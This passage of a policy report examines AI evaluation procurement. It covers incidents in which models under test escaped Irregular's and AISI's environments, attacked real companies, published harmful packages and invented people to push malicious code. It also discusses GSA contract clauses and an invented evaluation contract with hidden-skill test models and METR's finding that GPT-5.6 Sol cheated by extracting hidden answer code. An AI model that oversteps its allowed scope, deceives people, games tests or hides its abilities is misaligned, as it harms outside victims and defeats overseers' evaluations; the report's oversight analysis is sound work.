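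In one exercise, the name Irregular invented for the target company matched a real internet address. Some models attacked the real company as if it belonged to the exercise. In four runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased Anthropic model attacked a third organisation.

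Anthropic found only six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a rate below one in 10,000 for its advanced simulations. Someone who read 1,000 of Anthropic's runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six, so reviewers should use an automated search of every run to find faults this rare.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, treats the events as a problem of supplier management more than of model capability. That fits the cause, but the models behaved differently, so an evaluator cannot assume that a model will make up for poor containment. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while Anthropic's unreleased model stopped. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such serious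 misbehaviour.

### Seven weeks of disclosures

The fault came to light because of a different attack, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during evaluations that OpenAI was running itself. Irregular had no part in that test (EDRM, 2026). OpenAI's models gained internet access by exploiting weaknesses in shared infrastructure, whereas in Irregular's tests the connection was already open.

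The news prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. It had identified three incidents by the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026). Google heard in late July, and the public learned of the incidents in stages.

| Developer | When the tests took place | When it became public | What the developer reported |
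|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From January | 30 July, with another case in September | Four incidents |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 4 August | A model exploited a real website |
| Meta | Early July | By 7 August | A model accessed information and changed a website's database |
| Google | May | 18 September | A model reached systems at three companies |

The January case and the details about Meta come from EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Nobody has published a total number of victims. Adding up the table could count the same victim more than once, because models from several developers attacked the company with the matching name.

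According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had decided that its incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had stopped by itself and caused no harm. Irregular wrote in its August account that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, but Google had not yet done so. A government that relied on public statements would have thought that only three developers were affected.

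### One fault or several

Irregular says all the disclosures refer to one underlying issue, which "originated from a single evaluation scenario". TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026) reports that the company repeated this claim after Google's disclosure.

Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with this, because each of its first three incidents took place in a different fictional scenario. Irregular's post deals mainly with the scenario in which the company name matched, but Irregular also concedes that most of the problems it found came from its controls on internet access. The most likely explanation is that the same kind of fault affected several scenarios, and that the matching name made one of them worse. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking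 postmortem*, objects that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one.

If the fault was confined to one scenario, a customer that never ordered that scenario has nothing to check. If it was in the network settings, any test with Irregular since January, or even earlier, could have had an open connection.

### A government had been a customer

The UK government hired Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, to work for the AI Security Institute. In February 2024 DSIT gave the firm a £195,434 contract for cyber evaluation and advice. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) states that the contract was awarded without competition because, for technical reasons, no other firm could supply the services. Two months later, DSIT (2024) raised the value by half, to £293,151.

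According to DSIT (2024), Pattern Labs then won a £459,000 contract, which ran from September 2024 to 16 June 2025, to plan and design evaluations. PublicTechnology describes what is probably the same contract, with the same start date and almost the same value, as research into attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

Both contracts ended at least six months before the earliest known incident. In September 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the UK government used Irregular's SOLVE framework, but no published record shows that a government's tests ran in the faulty environments. The case is therefore evidence of how evaluators can fail, but it does not show that a government contract failed.

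Governments may still have depended on Irregular indirectly. The firm's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* mentions that OpenAI cites Irregular's evaluations in the safety documents for several models, including GPT-5. An official who reads such a document relies on Irregular but has no contract with it.

### When every buyer uses the same evaluator

Suppose each evaluator has a 10 percent chance of a serious hidden fault in a given year. If four buyers use the same evaluator, there is a 10 percent chance that the fault affects all of them. If each uses a different one and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one buyer is affected rises to 34 percent, but the chance that all four are affected falls to one in 10,000. The average number of buyers affected per year is 0.4 in both cases.

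When many buyers rely on one supplier, a fault affects them all at once, even if faults are no more common. They then all need a replacement in the same week, from the few firms that can do the work. A second evaluation also loses its value if it uses the same environment as the first. A government that hired Irregular to check a developer's results from that environment could have reproduced the fault it was looking for.

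Sharing a supplier had one advantage, because Anthropic's search uncovered the problem for the other customers too. But those customers depended on Irregular to pass on the warning.

The customers could not see Irregular's network settings, but they could see much of what their models had done. Anthropic found the incidents in its own records of the tests and admits that both companies could have reviewed such records more thoroughly. A government's contractual right to see logs will achieve little unless someone reads them.

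### What Irregular promised to change

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It promised to add layers of protection, have staff review more of what models do during tests, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree on each test's setup with customers in writing, recheck invented names before every run, and arrange in advance how to share evidence after an incident.

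These measures are sensible, but Woodward noted that the post gave no dates, named nobody responsible and included no way for outsiders to check progress. Irregular also promised a white paper on safe testing, but it still had no publication date in early November.

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited time pressure when he explained the error in November. Customers are partly responsible for such deadlines. A government that wants results in three days should at least order the setup and its checks well before the model arrives.

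Buyers can also draw on other standards. In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend limiting a model's network access to an approved list and testing the controls before use. In November, the Australian government published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, which warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. A government can make such advice binding on an evaluator by writing it into the contract.

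### Terms that would have helped

A column in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, suggests three contract terms for buyers of such tests: a record of every run, notice of faults in shared equipment, and a right to have past runs checked. There is no evidence yet of how well these terms work, but each addresses something that went wrong here.

#### Records and logs

The run record would list the harness version, the network access, the targets, the model and its safeguards, the date, and whether other customers shared the equipment. It has to show the network access the test computers actually had. A record of the intended settings would have contained the same mistake at Irregular, because both sides thought the tests were isolated. Software could test the connection at the start of each run and save the result.

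The supplier should also keep the full logs for more than six months. Anthropic reported the January case in September, about eight months later, and by then a supplier with a six-month limit could have deleted the evidence. Two years after the contract ends would be a safer minimum. The government should hold its own copy in case the supplier closes or has a reason to delete the logs, and should protect that copy carefully, because the logs of a cyber test can contain working attacks.

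#### Later checks and notice

If a government asked months later whether any of its runs had used a faulty setup, the supplier could answer from these records instead of piecing together old emails. The contract should set a deadline for the answer and require a list of the affected runs.

Incident clauses usually cover only the customer's own project, but in this case the useful warning came from another customer's project. The contract should therefore require the evaluator to report a serious fault in any equipment the government has used, whichever customer's test exposed it. The notice need not name that customer. Irregular warned OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic, so a deadline of two working days seems realistic.

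#### Retests and liability

If the model attacked the wrong company during a test, the test did not properly measure what it could do to the intended target. The supplier should repeat affected tests at its own expense, or pay another firm to do so if the government has lost confidence in it. The parties may disagree about who caused the fault, as DWP and its suppliers did when DWP tried to make deductions for poor service. A simple rule would make the supplier pay unless it was following the government's written instructions. The government also needs the developer to keep the tested version available, since retesting a newer model would not correct the old result.

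Liability for harm to outsiders is more difficult. The companies that the models attacked had not agreed to any test, and a contract between a government and its evaluator cannot take away their right to sue. It can only settle which of the two parties ultimately pays. The evaluator could cover harm from its network, its choice of names and its monitoring, while the government covers harm from risks it ordered in writing, such as live internet access. The Record found no public statement on whether regulators had been told or whether any victim was considering legal action, so the potential size of such claims is unknown.

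A firm's promise to pay is useful only if the firm has the money. Irregular had raised $80 million by 2025, but a smaller evaluator might go bankrupt after one serious claim. The government could require evaluators to carry insurance, if insurers will sell it, or accept liability above a fixed limit.

Heavy liability could also discourage evaluators from looking for faults. Suppose a supplier finds a fault that would cost it £200,000 in retests if reported, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that someone else will find out. If exposure would cost it the same £200,000, staying silent has an expected cost of only £50,000. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the contract adds a penalty of more than £600,000 for concealment. The penalty for hiding a fault should therefore be much larger than the cost of reporting one.

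### The same risk inside government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in late July, during a test that it ran itself. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions targeting real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to support its request. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

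The institute had deliberately given the models this internet connection so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and had not told the models what they must not do online. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to solve by the permitted route. The institute had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The error did not involve hidden cost cuts, the main concern of Hart and colleagues.

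Controlling the equipment did help the institute once something had gone wrong. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The runs at Irregular in January, April and May, however, went unnoticed until at least late July. The institute was partly lucky, because it relied on general security monitoring, which might have missed less obvious traffic. It was also slower to warn OpenAI, which heard on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

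The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised its test designs. It was ready to resume most of its evaluation work about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Irregular had paused its affected tests in the same week as the institute's incident, so a government that used Irregular and the institute as backups for each other could have lost access to both evaluators' paused tests at once.

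## US federal terms for buying AI: very low prices and exit rules

Dependence on a supplier is also a risk when a government buys AI models for its own staff. In 2025 several AI developers began offering their products to US federal agencies for a dollar or less. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, arranged these offers under its OneGov programme. In September 2026 the GSA issued a standard contract clause for buying language models, which includes rules on how an agency can leave a supplier.

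### What agencies got for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). MeriTalk reported that the offer lasted a year and included training and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. The same month, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and other companies soon made similar offers.

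| Product | Opening price | Latest known terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 50% off usage, October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 40% off usage, no end date announced |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | Same price until 28 February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | Same price until 14 March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Same price until 30 April 2027 |

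The Grok and Perplexity dates come from *OneGov IT*, GSA's web page of offers. That page lists ChatGPT at $1 per user, not per agency, and news reports also give $1 per user for Claude. An agency with 50,000 employees would pay either $1 or $50,000, depending on which basis applies. At OpenAI's standard licence fee of $15 per user per month, it would pay $9 million a year.

Agencies took up the offers quickly, placing more than 120 orders by May 2026, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. Far fewer may use them, since OpenAI counted just over a million users across federal, state and local government.

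### What renewal costs

OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced the one-dollar price with charges based on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's new agreement has no minimum order and no access fee, according to GSA (2026). Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) also lists a progress check after one year and a promise of most-favoured pricing, which normally means no comparable customer gets a better price. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then introduced similar terms on 27 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Google has instead extended its opening price twice, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026).

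The discounts are known, but no published figure shows what agencies have spent under the new terms. If each of an agency's 50,000 employees uses $10 worth of ChatGPT a month at the standard rate, the agency pays $3 million a year at half price. If 1,000 of them use $1,000 worth a month instead, the bill rises to about $8.9 million. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester have warned that such bills are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

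GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.6 billion. If it measures savings against standard prices, that figure includes purchases that agencies would never have made at those prices.

### A cheap trial or a route to dependence

GSA presents the first offers as a trial. Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing arm, said that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long-term purchase. A NASA procurement official said the offers had helped "prove value", and some agencies used them to negotiate their own contracts, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. Several developers made offers at once, so an agency could compare their products for a few dollars. GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in, and agencies must still follow the usual competition rules when they place an order.

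Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thinks the real costs come later. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she worries that staff will build their work around a tool and then find it too troublesome to move, though she expects little technical lock-in to any one product. She wanted agencies to secure renewal terms before their staff start using a product, when agencies can bargain best. GSA had published no renewal plan a month before the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were due to end. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, adds that relying on a few companies would leave the government exposed if one of them suffered a breach.

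The two readings are compatible, because a useful trial also creates habits. The evidence so far does not establish low-balling, which is a narrower charge. The opening prices were surely below the cost of heavy use, but the companies have not published their costs. The price has since risen, as officials had said it would, but a return to ordinary prices does not by itself show that the developers are recovering early losses. A company can end a promotion without charging dependent customers more than new ones.

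OpenAI's and Anthropic's new discounts are open to state and local governments, including those that never had the $1 offer. An agency whose staff depend on ChatGPT gets the same discount as a newcomer, which is some evidence that the companies aren't using that dependence to recover their losses. A company could still recover its loss by raising standard prices for everyone, or through other products. Google's offer came with 20 percent off its cloud services, and Microsoft offered a free first year of its Copilot assistant alongside discounts on its office software. To detect this, GSA would have to track each agency's total spending with a supplier as well as the price of the chatbot.

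### The budget office's memorandum

In April 2025, four months before the first $1 offers, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to protect competition and avoid lock-in when they buy AI. Under its memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, contracts should settle who owns the data and anything made from it, and let the agency move its data to another supplier. Suppliers should not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.

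The memorandum instructs officials, and it binds a supplier only when an agency writes corresponding terms into a contract. A hurried or inexperienced buyer can write weak terms. A standard clause reduces that risk because the buyer does not have to draft the terms or negotiate each one from the start.

### What the GSA clause requires

GSA issued its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause is a "class deviation", which GSA can use before formal rulemaking. It goes into new GSA contracts, and officials may add it to existing ones. GSA also plans to add it to the supply contracts through which agencies order OneGov products, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

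#### Data and intellectual property

The government owns what it puts into a model and what comes out. The supplier must keep this data separate from other customers' data and may not use it to train or improve models unless the contract expressly allows it. The supplier also may not sell the data or use it for advertising, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026).

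The definition of outputs leaves out metadata and logs, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) points out. This is a serious gap for a buyer of AI evaluations, who needs the logs to check the testers' work, though it may matter little to an agency that uses a chatbot to draft letters. A separate term gives the government an audit trail with a summary of any intermediate steps the system records, but a summary may not be enough to check a test.

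The supplier keeps its model and its earlier software and data, even if it improves them during the contract. The government gets a licence to use the model and owns custom developments made for it. In practice, it could be hard to tell the supplier's improvements from custom developments. If a supplier learns a better general method while adjusting its model for an agency, it keeps the method as long as the method does not contain, derive from or reveal government data.

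#### Notice of changes

These are the main deadlines, according to *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (Legal 500, 2026) and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| Event | When the supplier must tell the agency |
|---|---|
| It adds or replaces a language model | 30 days beforehand |
| The model's developer decides to retire it | Within 5 business days of the developer's notice |
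| A change materially weakens safeguards, worsens performance or increases bias | Within 7 days |
| It learns of a material breach of the clause | Within 72 hours |
| It discovers an incident that may affect government data | Within 72 hours, with daily updates |

Thirty days is long enough for an agency to run a standard set of questions on the old and new models and compare the answers, if it can use both. After an incident, the supplier must also preserve evidence for 90 days. That duty appears to begin only when someone discovers the incident, so it would not protect the records of a fault that stays hidden for months, as Irregular's did.

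The clause also lets the government run automated tests on the model for safety, truthfulness, bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. An agency that wants an outside evaluator to run these tests should say so in the contract, because a supplier might otherwise argue that only officials may run them.

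#### Leaving the supplier

The supplier must help the agency export its data in open or standard formats and must not impose restrictions that materially hinder a move to another service. When the contract ends, the supplier must permanently delete the government's data and the custom developments, and document the deletion. The deletion must cover backups and the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of any model the supplier adjusted for the agency.

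An agency therefore has to decide what it wants to keep before the deletion starts. If it has paid for a customised model, the next supplier will not be able to run it from exported documents alone. The contracting officer can order the supplier in writing not to delete something. However, Legal 500 advises agencies and suppliers to arrange exports and access to customised parts before they sign the contract, because doing so at the end may be costly or technically impracticable.

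The clause's main weakness is its cap on what the supplier owes when a contract fails. If the government ends an order because the supplier failed, the supplier owes at most 25 percent of that order's value towards the cost of removing the system. On a $0.47 order for Gemini, that would be about 12 cents. Usage pricing creates a milder version of the problem, since an agency that leaves early may have spent little. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had a similar problem with its cap on deductions. A fixed sum, or a share of the agency's expected switching cost, would protect the buyer better.

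### What changed after the March draft

GSA published a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June. Suppliers objected strongly to the first, and GSA narrowed it considerably.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
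| Foreign components | Banned | Suppliers maximise the use of US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Neutrality | Detailed "Unbiased AI Principles" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Cost of removing a failed system | Supplier pays "reasonable" costs | Supplier pays at most 25% of the order |

Some of these changes make the clause more workable. A ban on every foreign component could have excluded products that contain a small piece of open-source software written abroad. The cap on removal costs mainly benefits suppliers. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) notes that the March draft also provided for access to old and new models at the same time. Under the final clause, when another company retires a model, the supplier must use its best efforts to provide the successor. That keeps the service running, but an agency that wants to compare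 the two models also needs the old one for a while.

### Whether the clause covers an evaluation

The clause applies only when the government is buying a language model, or a system in which one is a material feature, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It does not apply if the supplier uses a model only for its internal work, or if the model is incidental to the product, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The clause governs GSA's contracts, not those of every agency, so CAISI or the Pentagon would have to add similar terms itself if it hired an evaluator under its own contract.

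Suppose an agency uses a GSA contract to hire a firm to find out whether a developer's new model helps novices carry out cyberattacks. The firm writes private questions, sends them to the model through its own account with the developer, uses a second model to help grade the answers, and delivers a report. The questions arguably count as government data because the firm submits them on the government's behalf. But the agency is buying a report and never uses either model, so the first condition isn't met. The grading model also looks like one of the internal systems the clause excludes.

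The agency therefore loses the protection it most needs, because the clause would not stop the developer from training on the private questions and the developer's ordinary terms might allow it. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) warns that most commercial AI platforms' standard terms do not rule out training on customers' data. The June draft might have covered this contract, because it applied whenever a language model would process government data, including data created for the government. GSA narrowed that test to spare contractors who use AI in their back offices, but the change also excludes evaluators.

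Now suppose the agency buys a testing platform from the same firm. Officials upload their own questions, and a language model inside the platform writes hostile prompts and grades the answers. The clause applies because the model is a material feature of the purchase and receives government data directly. The firm must give 30 days' notice before it replaces the grading model. This notice is useful because a new model might score the same answers differently. The firm must also let the agency export its questions and results.

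Even then, the clause covers the model that does the grading, and it would cover the model under test only if the firm supplied it as part of the platform. If the agency connects the platform to a developer's model under a separate agreement, that agreement has to protect the questions. A harness that contains no language model and only connects to other companies' models would probably fall outside the clause.

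A contracting officer could try to apply the whole clause to the first contract anyway, but some of its terms would fit badly. An evaluator may learn that a developer is changing its model only when the developer announces it, so the evaluator cannot give 30 days' notice. If the evaluator deleted all the government's data at the end of the contract, as the clause normally requires, it would destroy its copy of the evidence behind its report.

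## An AI evaluation contract, clause by clause

GSA's standard clause doesn't cover most purchases of AI evaluations, so a government that wants protection has to write its own terms. The contract described here and its prices are invented. In it, a national institute pays for three years of tests of how well new AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One firm, the lead supplier, writes a private set of test tasks and evaluates six models, two a year. A second firm, the checker, repeats some of the lead supplier's work.

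| Item | Cost over three years (£) |
|---|---|
| First set of test tasks | 250,000 |
| Six evaluations at £125,000 each | 750,000 |
| Two new sets of tasks, if the institute orders them | 240,000 |
| Back-checks, assuming two at £100,000 each | 200,000 |
| Paid trial for two finalists | 50,000 |
| Test models with known abilities | 40,000 |
| Portable materials and a handover rehearsal | 70,000 |
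| Total | 1,600,000 |

The table leaves out computing costs, which the institute reimburses. The first two items make up the £1.0 million of core work that firms bid for. The last four total £360,000, which the institute spends on choosing a good supplier, checking it and being able to replace it.

### Choosing the lead supplier

Governments often score bids by giving quality and price fixed weights. If quality counts for 70 percent and price for 30 percent, a firm's price points equal 30 times the lowest bid divided by its own bid.

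| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality mark out of 100 | 80 | 65 |
| Price | £1.0 million | £0.6 million |
| Quality points | 56 | 45.5 |
| Price points | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 74 | 75.5 |

B wins, although quality has more than twice the weight of price. The price gap is worth 12 points and the quality gap only 10.5.

This formula rewards bidding below cost. If B's work costs £0.9 million and B bids that amount, A gets 27 price points and wins by 83 to 75.5. B can win only by bidding below £0.65 million, which means losing more than £250,000. If B later recovers the loss through changes to the contract, the institute will have paid about £0.9 million for the worse bid.

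A bid with no chance of winning can also change which firm wins. Suppose a third firm bids £0.4 million for very poor work, with a quality mark of 30. It comes last, but as the lowest bid it cuts A's price points to 12 and B's to 20. A now beats B by 68 to 65.5, though neither has changed its offer. A firm that understood the formula could ask a friendly company to submit such a bid.

With only A and B bidding, A would win if quality counted for 73 percent or more. In its guidance on the UK's procurement law, the Welsh Government advises buyers to test different weightings on imagined bids before they choose one. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed that quality should count for at least 30 percent of the marks, or 50 percent in labour-intensive contracts, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU proposes simpler public tender rules, 'Buy European' criteria* (2026). Such a minimum would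 not have helped here, because the institute's 70 percent is already well above both figures. National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act* explains that buyers could depart from the minimum if they gave reasons, and that the negotiators aim to finish at the end of 2027.

The invented contract therefore takes price out of the competition.

> The core work has a fixed price of £1.0 million. Firms compete on the quality and amount of work they offer for that sum. The winner's written promises become terms of the contract.

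A now wins by 80 marks to 65. B could improve its offer, since it would have another £0.4 million to spend, but it would need to gain more than 15 marks to win. The institute pays £0.4 million more than B first asked, which it could have spent on extra checks. The better bid is probably worth the difference for this kind of test, because a check can reveal weak elicitation but cannot fix it.

The EU's 2014 procurement directive, in its *Rules on Public Contracts*, expressly allows buyers to fix the price and have bidders compete on quality alone. The UK's *Procurement Act 2023* sets no minimum weight for price, so it seems to allow this too.

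A firm can defeat this clause by promising more in its bid than it can deliver, as Atos did for the disability assessments. Making the promises binding helps, as in the institute's contract with RAND Europe, but the buyer still has to notice when a supplier breaks them. The institute therefore pays two finalists £25,000 each to test the same model before it chooses between them, much as the Inland Revenue helped with rivals' bid costs. It gives most of the quality marks for what the finalists find and how they record it. A finalist might put its best people on the trial and move them elsewhere afterwards, so the contract names the specialists and lets the institute refuse replacements.

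### What the law does about very low bids

A buyer that keeps price in the competition can turn to the rules on suspiciously low bids, though these might not have stopped B.

Under the EU directive, a buyer must ask a firm to explain a price that appears abnormally low. According to *Rules on Public Contracts*, the firm can point to factors such as an economical way of working or unusually favourable conditions. The buyer may reject the bid only if the evidence does not adequately explain the price. It must reject a bid that is low because the firm breaks environmental, social or labour law. An EU court judgment in the legal database lagen.nu reproduces this part of the directive.

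British buyers have more freedom to ignore an abnormally low price. Earlier regulations often required them to question it, but the Welsh Government notes that the 2023 Act does not. Before rejecting such a bid, a buyer must tell the firm and give it a reasonable chance to show that it can do the work for that price. If the firm succeeds, the buyer must keep the bid in the competition.

The British test is whether the firm can perform the contract, not whether its price covers its costs. A firm with rich investors could truthfully answer that it can afford the loss, and it would not have to explain how it hopes to recover the money.

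The US Federal Acquisition Regulation calls low-balling "buying-in" and defines it in *3.501-1 Definition*. *3.501-2 General* requires officials to keep the supplier from recovering the loss from its low bid through change orders, or through follow-on contracts whose costs officials analyse. It also recommends getting a price for as much of the whole programme as practical, either through a single price covering several years or through fixed-price options for whatever else the government expects to need.

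These rules may change. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) told its buyers that the interim rewrite kept this part of the regulation "with minimal deletions". According to the U.S. Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, a proposal for permanent text followed in 2026, with comments due by 23 July.

The American approach best fits DeAngelo's account of low-balling, because a price for the whole programme removes much of what the supplier could gain from changes during the contract. The institute copies it by fixing the price of all six evaluations and the new test sets at the start. This protects the institute for only three years, because at renewal the lead supplier can charge more if nobody else can take over, whatever it promised in its first bid.

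### Paying for work that others can repeat

The institute pays 20 percent of an evaluation's fee when it approves the test plan, 50 percent when it receives the report and complete logs, and the last 30 percent once someone outside the supplier has rerun a sample of the tests and obtained matching results. No payment depends on what the evaluation finds.

A supplier has a reason to stop testing early if it earns more for a reassuring result, and to exaggerate if it earns more for an alarming one. The clause removes both incentives, though the supplier may still hope that a welcome report will help it get the contract renewed.

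Withholding 30 percent of each fee also avoids the weakness of DWP's deductions, which shrank as suppliers fell behind. The institute still holds £37,500 when it checks the work.

The contract has to define "matching" carefully, because AI models give varying answers to the same task. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts, two honestly conducted runs of 200 attempts each can easily differ by up to nine percentage points by chance. A supplier should not lose money over such a difference, but a gap of 20 points would need an explanation, perhaps a different setting or a missing file.

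The supplier also needs protection from the institute. An official who dislikes a finding could call the work irreproducible and refuse to pay. The rerun must therefore happen within 20 working days, after which payment is due, and an outside expert settles disputes. These arrangements take some staff time, but the delayed payment is a larger burden for a small firm, which has to pay its employees while it waits.

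A supplier can satisfy this clause with lazy work. If it tries one simple prompt and the model fails, anyone who repeats that prompt will see the same failure.

### How hard the supplier has to try

> Named specialists spend at least 60 working days on each model. They attempt every task at least 50 times, with the institute's standard agent and with the best agent they can build. They continue until two further five-day rounds raise the share of tasks solved by less than two percentage points.

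Repeat attempts are important because an attacker can also try again. Suppose a model can break into a certain system in 5 percent of attempts. In ten attempts, the testers have a 60 percent chance of never seeing it succeed. In 50 attempts the chance falls to 8 percent, and in 100 it is below 1 percent. These figures assume the attempts are independent.

The institute pays the computing bills separately, so the supplier saves nothing on computing by making fewer attempts. The institute also has to specify staff time, or the supplier could profit from the kind of hidden cost cut that Hart and colleagues describe. At £600 a day, 60 days of staff time cost the supplier £36,000, a little under a third of its fee, so a firm that did only half the work could keep £18,000.

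The specialists also need suitable access to the model. When METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software. It also let METR read the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). The invented contract asks for similar access. If a developer gives the specialists too little access or time, the specialists must mark the result as incomplete.

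A supplier could send its specialists to the office for 60 days but have them do little work. It could also deliberately run two unproductive rounds to trigger the stopping rule. The government could spot an idle week in the logs, but it might not notice that a week's prompts were unimaginative.

### Back-checks and models with known abilities

After each evaluation, the institute rolls a die. On a one or a two, the checker retests the model with its own equipment and methods, without seeing the lead supplier's results. If the lead supplier did less work than it agreed to, it loses the fee for that evaluation.

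Random back-checks were part of the reform in Gujarat that eliminated most false reports of compliance. If the institute rolls a die to decide whether to check each evaluation, the lead supplier cannot relax after the second check, as it could if the institute had announced exactly two. The institute should expect two checks in six evaluations, but it needs some money in reserve because there is about a 10 percent chance of four or more.

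Losing the £125,000 fee is a large enough penalty to deter the lead supplier from doing a half-finished job if the checker is reasonably good. If a check exposes such shortcuts half the time, the supplier has a one-in-six chance of being caught after any evaluation, so the penalty has to exceed six times the £18,000 the supplier saves, or £108,000. If checks expose shortcuts only one time in five, the penalty would have to exceed £270,000, so losing the fee would not be enough.

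The lead supplier loses its fee only for skipping agreed work. If the checker gets a model to succeed where the lead supplier failed, the lead supplier may just have missed a clever method. The institute then compares the two teams' records and adds the new method to the next test plan. The contract gives the checker no bonus in such cases, because a bonus would make its pay depend on what it finds and tempt it to count doubtful successes. This holds even though a success would be fairly easy to verify, since the checker could show the attack that worked.

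Two firms in a small market might be lenient with each other, especially if they expect to swap roles one day. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that staff observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditors and the industry. The invented contract applies both rules to the lead supplier and the checker, and to any dealings between them.

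#### A model that hides what it can do

Even an honest second team may fail where the first did. The institute can learn more from a model whose abilities it already knows.

Once a year, the institute gives the lead supplier a model that the institute has trained to hide a particular skill. The model has a neutral name, and the supplier tests it like any other. If the supplier fails to find the skill, it must revise its methods before the next evaluation.

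The institute could take an open model that reliably solves 20 of the tasks and train it to fail them unless a user approaches it in a certain way. If the supplier then reports that the model cannot solve them, the institute knows that the report is wrong, which is a more definite answer than any ordinary back-check gives.

None of the public contracts described earlier offers evidence on this clause, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The supplier's engineers may recognise the model from its style or speed and try harder than usual. A skill that the institute has hidden may also be easier or harder to find than one that a model hides for other reasons. Passing the test usefully shows that a supplier can find one kind of hidden ability, but it does not prove that the supplier's other reports are complete. The £40,000 pays for preparing the models, and each test also takes some of the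 supplier's time.

### Scoring rules written before the first run

Two honest evaluators can observe the same model behavior and report very different scores. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a clear example. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated during the tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

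| How METR counts an attempt that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

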